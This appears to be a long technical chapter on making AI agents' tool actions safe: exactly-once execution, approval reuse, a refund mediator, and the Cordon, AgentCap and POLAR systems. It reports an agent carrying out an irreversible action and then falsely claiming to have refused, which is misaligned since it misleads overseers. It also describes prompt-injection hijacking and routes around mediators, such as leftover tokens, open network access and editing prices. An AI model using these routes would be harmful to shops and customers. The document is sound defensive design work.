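In the ACRFence paper, Zheng and colleagues examined 12 major agent frameworks and found that none ensured each tool action took effect exactly once. They found at least 45 reported problems, including repeated charges in n8n and resent emails in CrewAI. The number of reports does not show how often a framework fails, because popular frameworks attract more reports. Some reports concern faults other than repeated actions, such as an undo command in Cursor that reverted the work of unrelated agents.

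Direct measurements are more informative. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested specific releases of five frameworks. Most of the tests used ordinary programs in place of language models, so any repeated action in those tests came from the framework. Khan counted actions using a record kept outside the framework's saved state.

| Framework | What Khan observed |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Repeated completed work after a kill, even though it had saved the result |
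| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeated completed work after a restoration, contrary to its documentation |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Repeated earlier work in one way of waiting for a person, as its documentation warns, but not in another |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Refused to resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Repeated no actions when the test restored saved state |

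LangGraph did not repeat finished work when it resumed after a planned pause for human approval, so a developer who tested only pauses would miss the fault. CrewAI's fault could be harder to notice because, in one test, its saved counter showed the correct total although a step had run twice. A shop that checked only the framework's state would not discover a second refund.

Khan also ran the task on DBOS, a system that records the result of each step and reuses it during recovery. After a kill, DBOS did not repeat the recorded step. It took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph's ordinary storage to respond to an approval, which may matter little if a person has taken several minutes to decide. If the kill comes after an outside payment but before DBOS records the result, avoiding a second payment would still require a key at the payment service.

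### Approvals used more than once

Restoring an agent can also bring back permission it has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data by issuing a single-use token. The agent deletes the data, and a dishonest employee then restores the agent to the moment just after the approval. The agent has the token again and no memory of using it, so the employee tells it to delete another customer's data.

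In the ACRFence tests, both attempts to reuse a token succeeded when the service checked only the token's signature, but every attempt failed when the service kept its own list of used tokens. The service that performs the action should therefore record each use and accept the token only for the customer and action that the manager approved. An approval may be out of date by the time a task restarts, so the supervisor should confirm that it still applies.

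Checking an approval and marking it as used must be one indivisible step. Khan had up to 16 processes resume the same paused LangGraph task at once. With 16 processes, one approval triggered the action 16 times in all ten trials on each of two databases. LangGraph did not treat the approval as used until the approved step had finished, so a slow step, such as a slow payment, left more time for another process to use the same approval.

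Khan's repair, REMIT, has an optional setting for this fault. When it is on, the first process claims the approval in the shared database, and REMIT blocks the others before they run the approved step. REMIT also fixes two other LangGraph faults. If a person returned to an earlier approval request and gave a different answer, LangGraph reused the first answer, so a later refusal could still count as approval. LangGraph could also save invalid data without warning.

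Khan reports no fix for LangGraph repeating finished work after a kill. A shop that uses LangGraph with REMIT would therefore still need its own ledger and a fixed key that the payment service recognises.

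## How a mediator carries out actions the worker cannot

The trusted program that keeps the ledger can also hold the payment token and decide whether to make each payment. It is then a mediator, like OpenSSH's monitor, and the worker can only send it requests.

### The 40-dollar refund as a request

The worker's request should be typed, meaning that it has a fixed set of fields and each field accepts one kind of value. If the broken item is a 40-dollar lamp, the worker might send:

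```
action:     refund_item
order:      5530
item:       2
amount:     4000 cents
recipient:  payment method 77
reason:     arrived_damaged
```

The reason in the request comes from a short list, and the recipient is identified by the shop's own reference number for a payment method. No field accepts free text, so a hijacked worker has little room to hide a token or an instruction in the request.

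When the supervisor launches the worker, it opens a private connection between the worker and the mediator, and tells the mediator that this connection belongs to case 812. Requests have no field for the task's identity, because a hijacked worker could fill in another task's. Like a credential proxy, the mediator stops accepting requests on the connection when the supervisor kills the worker.

The mediator then handles the request like this:

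```
refund_item(connection, request):
    task  = find_open_task(connection)
    order = order_database.read(request.order)
    item  = order.item(request.item)
    refuse unless all of these are true:
        order is the one attached to task.case
        request.recipient == order.payment_method
        request.amount == item.price_paid
        policy allows refunds for request.reason
    if policy requires approval:
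        refuse unless a person approves this exact request
        repeat the checks above
    result = perform((order.id, item.id, "refund"), request)
    return result.status, result.amount, result.receipt_number
```

The mediator reads the price and payment method from the order database over its own connection. If it used the worker's copies, it would only be comparing the worker's values with one another. The link between the case and the order must also come from a trusted source, such as the page where the customer logged in to complain, not from the text of the complaint.

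| What a hijacked worker tries | What the mediator compares | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the amount to 4,000 dollars | The amount with the price paid for the lamp | The mediator refuses |
| Changes the recipient to an attacker | The recipient with the payment method used for the order | The mediator refuses |
| Names another customer's order | The order with the one attached to the case | The mediator refuses |
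| Sends the same request twice | The order and item with the ledger | The mediator returns the first result without paying again |

The `perform` step is the ledger procedure that makes retries safe, except that it builds the identifier from the order and the item. If the identifier were something like "case 812, first refund", a customer could open a second case about the same lamp and collect another 40 dollars.

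The mediator could work out the amount and recipient itself, which would leave an attacker fewer fields to tamper with. A shop might still keep them in the request, because a mismatch with the mediator's values suggests that the worker is mistaken or hijacked.

The mediator returns only a status, an amount and a receipt number to the worker. The payment service's full reply might contain card details or a new credential, which the worker doesn't need to write its email.

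If a person has to approve the refund, the decision may take much longer than 120 seconds, but the supervisor does not need to keep the worker alive until then. The mediator can hold the request, repeat its checks once someone approves, and make the payment. The supervisor can then start a fresh worker to write to the customer. But a pending request is a form of residual access, since a hijacked worker may have sent it just before the kill. If the supervisor killed the worker because something looked wrong, it should also cancel that worker's pending requests.

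### Anderson's three requirements

The idea of sending every access through one trusted checker is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the United States Air Force, dealt with computers that had to be shared by people with different security clearances, some of whom could run any program they wrote. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use a program, file or device against a list of what the current user may do. Any mechanism that implements a reference monitor has to meet three requirements.

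The mediator must always be invoked. Anderson reasoned that any program that can skip the check is part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. The shop must therefore ensure that no worker can cause a refund except through the mediator.

The mediator must be tamper-proof, because a worker that can edit the mediator's code or refund policy can make it approve anything. The mediator therefore has to run outside the worker, and the worker should have only read access to the orders.

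The mediator must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly and that nothing bypasses it. Anderson did not accept attacks by hired experts as a substitute, because a failed attack leaves the system's security unknown.

GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers, failed all three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended this check while most of the operating system ran, even when the operating system was working for a user. GCOS III did not qualify as the reference monitor itself, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify and testers had already broken into it several times.

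A mediator can fail in the same way if it grows. A mediator that only issues refunds could be a few hundred lines of code plus a payment library, but it would be much harder to verify if it handled every tool an agent might want and consulted a language model about unclear cases.

Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) describes another weakness of the period's operating systems. In most of them, a service could not identify the program that called it, so it could not check whether the request was valid for that caller. A mediator would have the same problem if all the shop's workers shared one connection to it. It is authorized to refund any order, but it could not check which orders each worker was entitled to ask about.

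### Ways around the mediator

Suppose a developer adds the mediator but leaves the old payment token in the worker's environment variables so that an existing script keeps working. A hijacked worker can read the token and call the payment service directly, with no check on the amount or recipient. The mediator then restrains only well-behaved workers, which still send their refunds through it. The shop has to remove the token from the worker and also revoke it, since an earlier worker may have copied it.

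An open network route is a problem even if the worker has no credentials. The payment service will reject a refund request without a token, but a worker can post a customer's details to a public website without any credential from the shop. An attacker could also put a token for their own storage account in the text of the complaint, which would let the worker upload the details there. The worker can therefore bypass a mediator for outgoing messages unless the supervisor blocks its direct network access.

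A worker may also be able to get a refund issued indirectly. With access to the order database, it could change the lamp's price to 4,000 dollars and then send a matching refund request. With a mail token, it could ask an employee in the accounts department to make the payment. To ensure that refunds go only through the mediator, the operator has to find every other route and either close it or put it behind the same checks. It also helps to test from inside a worker that a direct refund fails.

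### Cordon

A mediator that approves or rejects each request as it arrives may pay the refund and only afterward detect the agent sending the customer's details to a stranger. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by holding back a task's outside effects until software can inspect them together. It adapts the database transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail.

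In the paper's main example, an agent investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. Each step is reasonable, but the summary may carry the key into the message.

Cordon intercepts each tool call after the agent has filled in the arguments and before the tool runs. It applies file changes to what Chen and colleagues call shadow state, a separate view of the workspace where only the agent sees its edits. It puts messages and other outside actions in an outbox, each with its destination, content and an idempotency key. Cordon also records lineage, a graph of the earlier results that contributed to each file change or message.

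When the task is ready to finish, Cordon applies this rule:

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

Here *T* is the transaction and *C* is the current set of constraints, made up of the user's intent, the agent's authority and the operator's policy. *E* is the set of outside effects, and *W* and *D* are the file writes and deletions. Cordon commits only if the whole transaction satisfies the constraints, every outside effect is still in the outbox, and Cordon can still undo every file change. It then copies the file changes into the real workspace and releases the outbox. If the transaction fails the check, Cordon discards both.

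For the refund, Cordon would hold the changed case file, the payment and the email together. If the email contained order details and was addressed to a stranger, the lineage graph would show customer data going to an unauthorised destination, and Cordon would stop the payment as well as the email. This is an advantage over checking each action separately, but some tasks need a reply partway through. If the email has to include the receipt number, the payment must go out before the agent can write the email. The shop would then need two transactions, and Cordon would have to approve the first before the email was written.

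Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows that combined nine types of existing defense, such as prompt filters and sandboxes, with five types of risk, including writes to sensitive files, leaks of secrets and mass deletions. With no defense, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. The existing defenses stopped 14 in time, missed 26 and detected five only afterward. Cordon intercepted all 45 before they took effect.

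The 14 out of 45 is a total for nine defenses, each tested on five cases, so it does not show how well several would work together. The researchers also built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for. A perfect score on 45 such cases shows that the mechanism works as designed, but Anderson's caution about failed attacks also applies here. Cordon did not reduce success on harmless tasks from subsets of two standard benchmarks. The score rose from 87.5% to 90% on one, which the researchers attributed to ordinary variation, and stayed at 100% on the other.

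| How Cordon handled risky effects | Mean time per workflow | Approval events in 45 workflows |
|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.55 seconds | 0 |
| Approve all | 31.35 seconds | 45 |
| Reject all | 23.64 seconds | 36 |
| Approve some, reject others | 31.12 seconds | 40 |

These times include waiting for approval. Excluding that wait, tasks took about a quarter less time with Cordon than without it, largely because Cordon cut off harmful work that the agent would otherwise have continued. Teams whose tasks are mostly harmless are unlikely to see that saving. Cordon's own work took 22% to 23% of the running time, excluding approval waits, which is a better guide to its overhead. The approval counts also matter because an interception often leads to a person being asked for approval, and it then prevents harm only if that person refuses.

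Cordon can also undo local mistakes. In 15 trials of deliberately failed tasks, it discarded the bad changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. But it cannot recall a message once the outbox releases it.

Cordon's guarantees cover only tools whose effects it can observe. It either rejects other tools or records that they went outside its control. Tracking lineage is also difficult, because a language model may draw on anything it has read when it writes a message. Linking each message to everything the model has read would raise many false alarms, but linking it to less could miss a leak. Chen and colleagues do not claim to prove that no secret can influence an outgoing message. There is also a lot to verify under Anderson's third requirement, because the prototype has about 14,400 lines of handwritten code, compared with 8,391 privileged lines in OpenSSH,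 and depends on a separate sandbox and database.

### AgentCap and limited-use tokens

A mediator can also issue a narrow permission for each call. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system in which a trusted wrapper passes on an agent's tool calls and requests a capability from a policy engine for each one. The capability is a signed token that specifies one agent, action, resource, purpose and session, with an expiry time and a limit on how many times the agent may use it. A gateway checks the token just before the call reaches the tool.

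In their sample banking policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The engine issues it only if seven conditions hold:

- the engine has not suspended the agent for suspicious behavior
- the requested capability is in the catalogue
- protected arguments, such as the recipient, have an acceptable source
- the policy permits the agent's stated purpose
- the agent's trust score is high enough, which for payments means at least 0.8
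- the agent already holds any capability that this one requires, such as permission to read the balance
- the new capability would not complete a forbidden combination

The check on sources is the most useful of these against prompt injection. AgentCap tracks which values came from the user's instructions or other trusted fields and which came only from untrusted text. The engine refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in a document the agent read, but allows it if the user also named that recipient.

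An agent can delegate a capability to another agent in the same session and, as in Agent libOS, can pass on only the same or narrower rights:

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*

When an agent delegates a permission, the action *a* and resource *r* stay the same. The budget *b* and expiry time *e* cannot increase, and the number of further delegations allowed, *d*, must fall each time, so every chain of delegations ends. The rule compares each recipient's permission only with that of the agent that delegated it. An agent with permission for one payment could therefore pass it to two workers and cause two payments, unless the software also deducts delegated calls from the original budget.

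The per-tool tokens in *SafeHarness* are simpler, and the system signs and issues them all when the session starts. Their limits on time and number of uses cap how many wrong refunds a hijacked worker can make, but do not restrict who receives them. In one of Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's tests, a comparison system that limited only time and number of calls let eight calls through before its budget ran out. In the same test, AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls and completed the legitimate work.

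*SafeHarness* combines its tokens with input filters, checks by a second model and rollback. On 200 tasks with one type of agent, the full system cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 49.2% to 26.4%. It is unclear how much the tokens contributed, and 26.4% is still far too high for payments.

AgentCap did better on two published benchmarks, though the figures are not directly comparable because the tasks and attacks differ. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

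| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in success on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

AgentDojo has 949 attacked cases and InjecAgent has 1,054, so the two zeros are good evidence that the mediator stops attacks of these kinds. They are weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who has studied the policy and looks for a gap in it. Each result comes from a single run. The researchers wrote the policies from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's own tasks, then froze them before testing. A shop cannot read its customers' requests in advance, so it will probably refuse more legitimate ones. Every check took less than 0.2 milliseconds,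 so speed is not a concern.

Some of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o aimed to change what the agent wrote, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Others used an argument that the policy did not protect, or reached a protected argument through a field that the policy had not marked as untrusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao attribute the latter two kinds of attack to policy gaps rather than enforcement failures. The distinction helps whoever has to fix the system, but it does not reduce the harm from a successful attack.

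Their sample payment policy would have such a gap if the shop used it for refunds. It protects the recipient but not the amount, so it would not stop a worker from sending the right customer 4,000 dollars. None of the seven conditions checks whether the agent has already made the payment. A budget of one makes each token single-use, but the agent could ask for another token, so the shop would still need its ledger.

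The token also has no field for the call's arguments. The engine checks the recipient when it issues the token, while the gateway later checks the action and resource. This is safe as long as the trusted wrapper sends exactly the call the engine approved. If the worker could present tokens itself, it might get approval for one recipient and then pay another. The refund mediator avoids this by checking and performing the same request.

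### Well-formed mistakes

A request can pass every check and still be wrong. The customer may be lying about the lamp, or the worker may have misread a complaint about late delivery as one about damage. The mediator pays in either case because the order, price and payment method all match. It can check whether the worker is allowed to make a request, but it often has no evidence about whether granting it is a good idea.

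The mediator still limits the loss from a hijacked worker, which could send any amount to anyone if it held the payment token. In case 812, the worst the worker can do through the mediator is refund each item in order 5530 once, to the customer who bought it. The shop can add limits that apply across cases, such as a maximum number of refunds per customer each month, to catch someone who files many false complaints. These limits have to be in the mediator because each new worker has no record of earlier cases.

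This works well for refunds because the price sets a limit. Messages are harder to check because the mediator can check the recipient's address but cannot easily tell whether the text is accurate or promises something the shop does not offer. Fixed templates with a few fields would help with routine messages but would make replies less helpful.

### Leaks made of permitted calls

Two actions that are harmless separately can cause a leak together. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, describe a user who asks an agent to start a new project by copying a settings file from an old one, and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub. The settings file contains a private key, so publishing the project makes the key public. The researchers saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic.

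Their remedy is to set a new policy for each call based on what has happened so far. Before a tool runs, software analyses its code to find out whether it can write files or use the network. The tool's developer also wraps each such operation in a small sandbox that enforces the policy for that call. If the settings file contains a key, the sandbox can hide it from the publishing command, which still publishes the rest of the project. If the file contains only harmless settings, the command can publish everything.

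Adam and colleagues compared their design with other defenses in three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. Their design made the right decision in all six cases. A single fixed sandbox was right in three, the same number as no protection. Code analysis alone was right in five, but it blocked a legitimate file change because it could not determine in advance where the tool would write.

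The test was only a demonstration with six cases. A trusted source supplied the correct policy for each call, including whether the file was sensitive, and writing that policy is the hardest part. The results show that software can enforce such a policy, but the test did not examine whether anything can reliably write one.

AgentCap forbids certain combinations of capabilities altogether. Before deployment, a program checks every pair of capabilities for any that combine access to sensitive data with a way to send it out. In a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, it found that six of the 28 possible pairs were forbidden and that no permitted pair would allow a leak. It also found that the rules for deleting a customer contradicted one another, so nobody could use that capability.

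If the rule counts only unexpired tokens, an agent could read a customer's record, wait for the reading token to expire and then obtain permission to send mail while the record is still in its conversation. A stricter rule would count everything the agent has read during the session. The refund agent would then need an exception to write to the customer whose order it read, which the mediator could limit to that customer's address.

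### Approval by habit

When software cannot judge a request, the mediator can ask a person, but Adam and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this approach. People tire of frequent prompts, and a prompt assumes that the person understands what the action will do. A reviewer may understand a long shell command no better than the software does. NVIDIA warns about developers who approve prompts without reading them, and the warning applies equally to people who approve refunds.

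The number of requests a person has to review affects how carefully they can check each one. If a shop handles 3,500 complaints a week and a person spends 30 seconds on each refund, the reviews take about 29 hours, and most of them will be identical. If the mediator asks only about the 2% that are unusually large or come from customers with several recent refunds, the 70 weekly reviews would take 35 minutes at the same pace, so the reviewer could spend several minutes on each instead.

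The mediator should write the approval question itself, using trusted data for the item, price, recipient and any earlier refunds. It can show the worker's explanation separately, labeled as possibly written by an attacker. Otherwise, the hidden instruction that misled the worker could also supply a persuasive reason for the refund.

Cordon ties each approval to one transaction, action, destination and time period, so approving one message does not permit the next. If nobody answers in time, the mediator should refuse. The shop can check whether its reviewers are still paying attention by occasionally sending them a request they should reject.

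### Shell commands and other general tools

Typed requests suit refunds because there are only a few ways to make one. For a shell, a "command" field would accept almost any action, so the mediator would again have to guess what a piece of text will do. Anderson made the same distinction in 1972. An ordinary computer of the time could run a reasonably secure database service if users could only submit queries, but it could not be made secure if they could write their own programs on it. Even with queries alone, hidden flaws in the underlying software remained a risk.

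The effects of a general tool are easier to control than the command itself. Cordon copies the workspace, runs the command there with no network access by default, and then lists the files that changed. In one test, a routine-looking helper command added a line to a file that controls remote login. Nothing in its description indicated this, but the change appeared in the list and Cordon blocked it. In another, a cleanup command stayed inside the permitted folder but deleted more files than the policy allowed. Because of the copying, each command takes longer to start as the workspace grows.

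Network access is harder to treat this way, because a program often needs a reply before it can continue. Cordon can let a command reach approved sites through a proxy, but a harmful request may still go to one of those sites.

The practical arrangement is to give the worker a shell without direct network access, plus a short list of typed requests it can send to the mediator for everything outside. A coding agent can then compile, test and delete files freely in its own copy of a project, but must send the mediator a request to publish a release. For work the list doesn't cover, such as exploring a web service whose operations nobody has listed, the operator can use a separate worker that has open network access and contains nothing confidential.

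## Deciding which actions are irreversible

To write the mediator's list of requests, the operator has to decide which actions are irreversible. An action is irreversible if the people responsible for it cannot fully restore what it changed. Publishing a customer's address clearly qualifies, but with many tools, whether the effects can be reversed depends on how the tool is used each time.

### Why a tool's name does not settle the matter

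Closing a browser tab can destroy text that a user has typed into a web page but not submitted. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this by reopening closed tabs in three browsers. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. An unsaved editor with formatting lost its text in all three browsers, while a page that saved every change on the computer recovered it in all three. The researchers set up and controlled the browsers differently, so the results are not a fair ranking of browsers. An agent would make the same tool call in each case, but only some of those calls would destroy someone's work.

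Whether a tool call is irreversible also depends on its arguments. A tool that runs database queries can read one order or delete them all, depending on the query. Checking only the query's first word can miss a change, because a query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading, can call a function that changes data.

Whether an action can be reversed also depends on whether anyone saved the earlier state. One tool in the tests committed a change to a database row before it returned, so a rollback could no longer undo it. When the test software had saved the old value beforehand, it could write that value back.

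A saved copy also helps only someone who is allowed to use it. If a worker removes its own access to a folder, a log may record the old settings exactly, but the worker can no longer restore them, so an administrator has to do it.

Undoing an agent's action can also undo changes other people have made since. In another test, an agent edited one paragraph of a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. A merge that compared all three versions removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. In Git, when a colleague had added a commit (a saved version) after the agent's, the usual command for undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

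Checking that a system looks as it did before the agent acted is therefore not enough. In one database test, deleting a table that the agent had created restored the original state exactly, but also deleted a row that someone had since added.

### Restoration and compensation

For exact restoration, Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions:

- someone has recorded the earlier state in full
- whoever is responsible for the action can write that state back without another person's help
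- nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state

When an action fails one of these conditions, another action may still make up for it, which is called compensation. For example, if the shop refunds 40 dollars to the wrong customer, it may be able to recover the money by charging the customer's card again. But both transactions stay on the customer's statement, the payment company may keep a fee, and the customer may dispute the charge.

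Once someone has read an email, the shop cannot take it back. Sending a correction may be good enough if the email gave the wrong delivery date, but it does not undo the disclosure if the email contained another customer's address.

Compensation also requires knowing which effects to compensate for. Ding and colleagues recommend linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. With those links, if the shop later found a false note in its agent's memory, it could list the refunds that relied on that note instead of reviewing every refund since the note appeared.

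An action that is easy to undo can still do a lot of harm. An operator may be able to reverse a customer's account suspension with one click, but the customer could miss an urgent order in the meantime. Operators therefore need limits on reversible actions too.

### The five Reversibility Classes

Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, Reversibility Classes, turns these distinctions into five levels. The examples below come from tools that they tested.

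| Level | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Viewing the changes selected for the next Git commit | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The three conditions for exact restoration hold | Making a Git commit | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known action gives an acceptable result at a limited, predictable cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
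| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the selection for the next Git commit | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the result | Running a query that changes a database | Never act without a person's authorisation |

In the R2 example, the result can differ only slightly from exact restoration. Deleting the new table usually returns the database to its earlier state, but an empty internal table remains if the new table numbered its rows automatically. The R3 example matters when a user has staged an early version of a file and then kept editing it. If the agent unstages the file, staging it again picks up the later version.

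If a call has several effects, the most serious one sets the level. Rules can lower the level for particular arguments only when the call matches a narrow form known to be safe. Any tool the software does not recognise is R4.

An operator can also lower a private file edit to R1 by arranging for other software to save a copy of the file first. If that software does not confirm the copy, the edit returns to its original level. This exception cannot cover payments or disclosures, because a copy of a file cannot reverse them.

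Sending content to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can later delete the stored message. However, if a change triggers a notification, the scheme rates the change and ignores the notification. An edit to a shared document could therefore be R1 even if the document service has emailed the new text to everyone who follows it. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance. Until then, an operator would be safer treating any notification that includes the content as a disclosure.

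### Checking the labels

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which programs called servers offer tools to agents. A server can describe each tool with four yes-or-no annotations: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. Any annotation the server leaves out defaults to the worst-case answer.

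In a blog post, the Model Context Protocol's developers (2026) explain that these annotations are hints and that software connecting to a server should not trust them unless it trusts the server. A malicious server can label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. Even accurate annotations describe only one tool at a time, so they cannot reveal a leak that results from combining several permitted calls. The developers recommend using the hints to decide when to show a warning, and relying on sandboxes and network controls for guarantees.

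The hints also do not indicate whether anyone can undo the action. "Destructive" here means that a tool removes or overwrites something instead of adding to it. Sending an email adds a message to an inbox, so it is not destructive, even though nobody can undo it.

To measure the difference, Waghmare and Sufi built a registry of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers and gave each a level from R0 to R4. They then translated the hints into the same levels for the 481 tools where this was possible. The two levels differed for 118 of those tools, or about a quarter. The level based on hints was higher for 85 and lower for 33. Ten tools were read-only according to their hints but R4 in the registry. Some of the mismatches were inevitable because no combination of hints translates to R2.

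The registry may be wrong in some of these cases. Waghmare and Sufi drafted it with the help of AI, and Sufi later reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148 of them. These ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. The review was not an independent check, because for 139 of the 148 tools Sufi approved batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed.

The review's ratings matched the registry's for 58 of the 68 tools labelled R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 rated tools in the three middle levels. Of the 31 tools listed as restorable in the registry, Sufi kept one at that level. The middle levels matter most to an operator because they determine which changes an agent may make without asking.

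Testing an undo procedure is more reliable than rating it. The registry labels Git commits R1 because a documented command undoes them. The command worked for ordinary commits, but when used on a commit that completed a merge of two branches, it restored the files and lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. The researchers' classification software passed all 738 checks they ran, but they derived the expected answers from the software's own rules. An operator can use the registry as a starting point, then test the undo procedure for each tool the worker will have.

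### Replaying recorded runs

The classification software can also consider what an agent has already done. Once the agent has read any data, a session guard raises to R4 every later call that could send data out, unless the operator has approved the destination. This includes requests for web pages, because an agent can put a customer's details in the address it requests from an attacker's site, and the attacker can then read them in the site's log.

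Waghmare and Sufi applied the guard to 2,158 recorded agent runs from AgentDojo and τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Of these runs, 949 contained an injected attack, and the attack succeeded in 47. They could link 29 of the successes to a particular action.

| Rule | Attack actions it would have stopped to ask about | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
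| Ask before writes but not reads | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The guard caught 11 more attacks than the read/write rule, with nine more requests. All 11 depend on treating web retrieval as a possible disclosure. When the researchers counted retrieval as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18 attacks, the same as the read/write rule. Treating retrieval as a possible disclosure is reasonable because it can leak data, but an operator could make the same change to a read/write rule without adopting five levels.

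The total of nine extra requests also understates the increase for agents that use the web. The two rules produced requests equally often in all 1,112 τ²-bench runs. In AgentDojo's 21 harmless runs in a simulated Slack workspace, requests rose from 34 to 47, or 38%, but a small fall in another group of tasks offset part of that rise. Both rules would produce many requests. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished under the guard without a request.

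A replay cannot show whether the agent would have stopped after a refusal or found another way to leak the data. The recordings all come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model since superseded, and a newer model could behave differently in both the attacks and the harmless tasks. No published test has yet run a live agent under the guard.

### POLAR's computed recovery paths

A fixed label can miss that an action is reversible today but will not be tomorrow. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for a way to undo a change each time an agent proposes one. People first write down how each tool's effects can be undone. Before a call, POLAR uses these entries and the current state of the database to try to assemble a sequence of steps that would reverse the call.

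Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, the confidence that the person who wrote the entry has in it. An inverse that works only under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds now and 0 if it does not. A step that compensates at a cost scores

*w* × (1 − *l*),

where *l* is the share lost, such as a fee. Using up something irreplaceable scores 0, as does any effect on an outside party. The lowest-scoring step sets the score for the whole sequence, and POLAR refuses the call if that score is below 0.80. For example, with *w* = 0.95, a loss of 0.10 gives 0.855 and the call goes ahead, but a loss of 0.20 gives 0.76 and POLAR refuses it.

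On τ²-bench, POLAR improved the average task score in eight of 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks, four of the six models scored 0.11 to 0.18 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Retail scores often fell, and gpt-oss-120B's dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked 150 of that model's attempts to process returns, because it classifies a return as an effect on an outside party. POLAR would be of little use to a shop for refunds unless that rule were changed.

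Even the airline gains may not come from the search for recovery sequences. In one test, Kang and colleagues let POLAR accept only exact inverses. The airline entries contain none, so POLAR refused nearly every change. Its score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. A rule that refused all changes might have done as well. The researchers also did not run any of the recovery sequences or check whether the blocked calls were harmful.

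POLAR improves on Reversibility Classes by taking the current state into account, but both rely on people's claims about what can be undone, and the Git merge shows how such a claim can fail. Both at least avoid leaving the decision to the agent's model. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents recognise when not to act, found cases in which an agent carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused, so an agent's own account is a poor guide even to what it has already done.

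### When the user changes the request

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies actions for a different purpose, to let a user change the instructions while an agent is working. It sorts actions into idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. It uses "idempotent" for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, which is narrower than the usual meaning. If a new instruction conflicts with a compensable action the agent has already taken, some loss is unavoidable. If it conflicts with an irreversible one, no planning method can satisfy the new instruction in full. This follows from the definitions, but it means a better model cannot make up for tools whose actions cannot be undone.

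The three schemes mostly agree about reading data and about changes with an exact inverse. They differ on actions that reach other people.

| Action | Reversibility Classes | POLAR | *Revisable by Design* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a record | R0 | Not scored | Idempotent |
| Make a booking that can be cancelled for a fee | R2, if the cost is known and acceptable | Compensable | Compensable |
| Send an email to a customer | R4 | Outside effect, score 0 | Compensable, by sending a correction |

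Calling an email compensable makes sense when a user changes a party from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue, because a second email can tell the guests all they need to know. But R4 is the better label for a mediator, which has to allow for a hijacked worker putting secrets in the email.

When an instruction changes, the method in *Revisable by Design* finds the earliest conflicting action that has no exact inverse, compensates for it and everything after it, and continues from there. In tests with DeepSeek-V3, the method scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and threw away 0.78 completed steps per run. Starting from scratch scored 3.17, a difference within the margin of error, and threw away 11.41 steps.

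The amount of wasted work also depended on when the change arrived. In simulations that used a scripted stand-in for the model, a change that arrived before any compensable or irreversible action wasted no work under either method. Near the end of the task, the same change wasted 2.10 steps under the new method and 7.67 with a restart. All the tools were simulated, so the exact figures may not carry over to real services, but the pattern supports Zhai and colleagues' advice to put irreversible steps last.

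### Postponing the irreversible step

Operators can often split an irreversible action into two steps, which is called staging. First the worker prepares the change in a form that is easy to discard, and then a separate step, the commit, makes it permanent.

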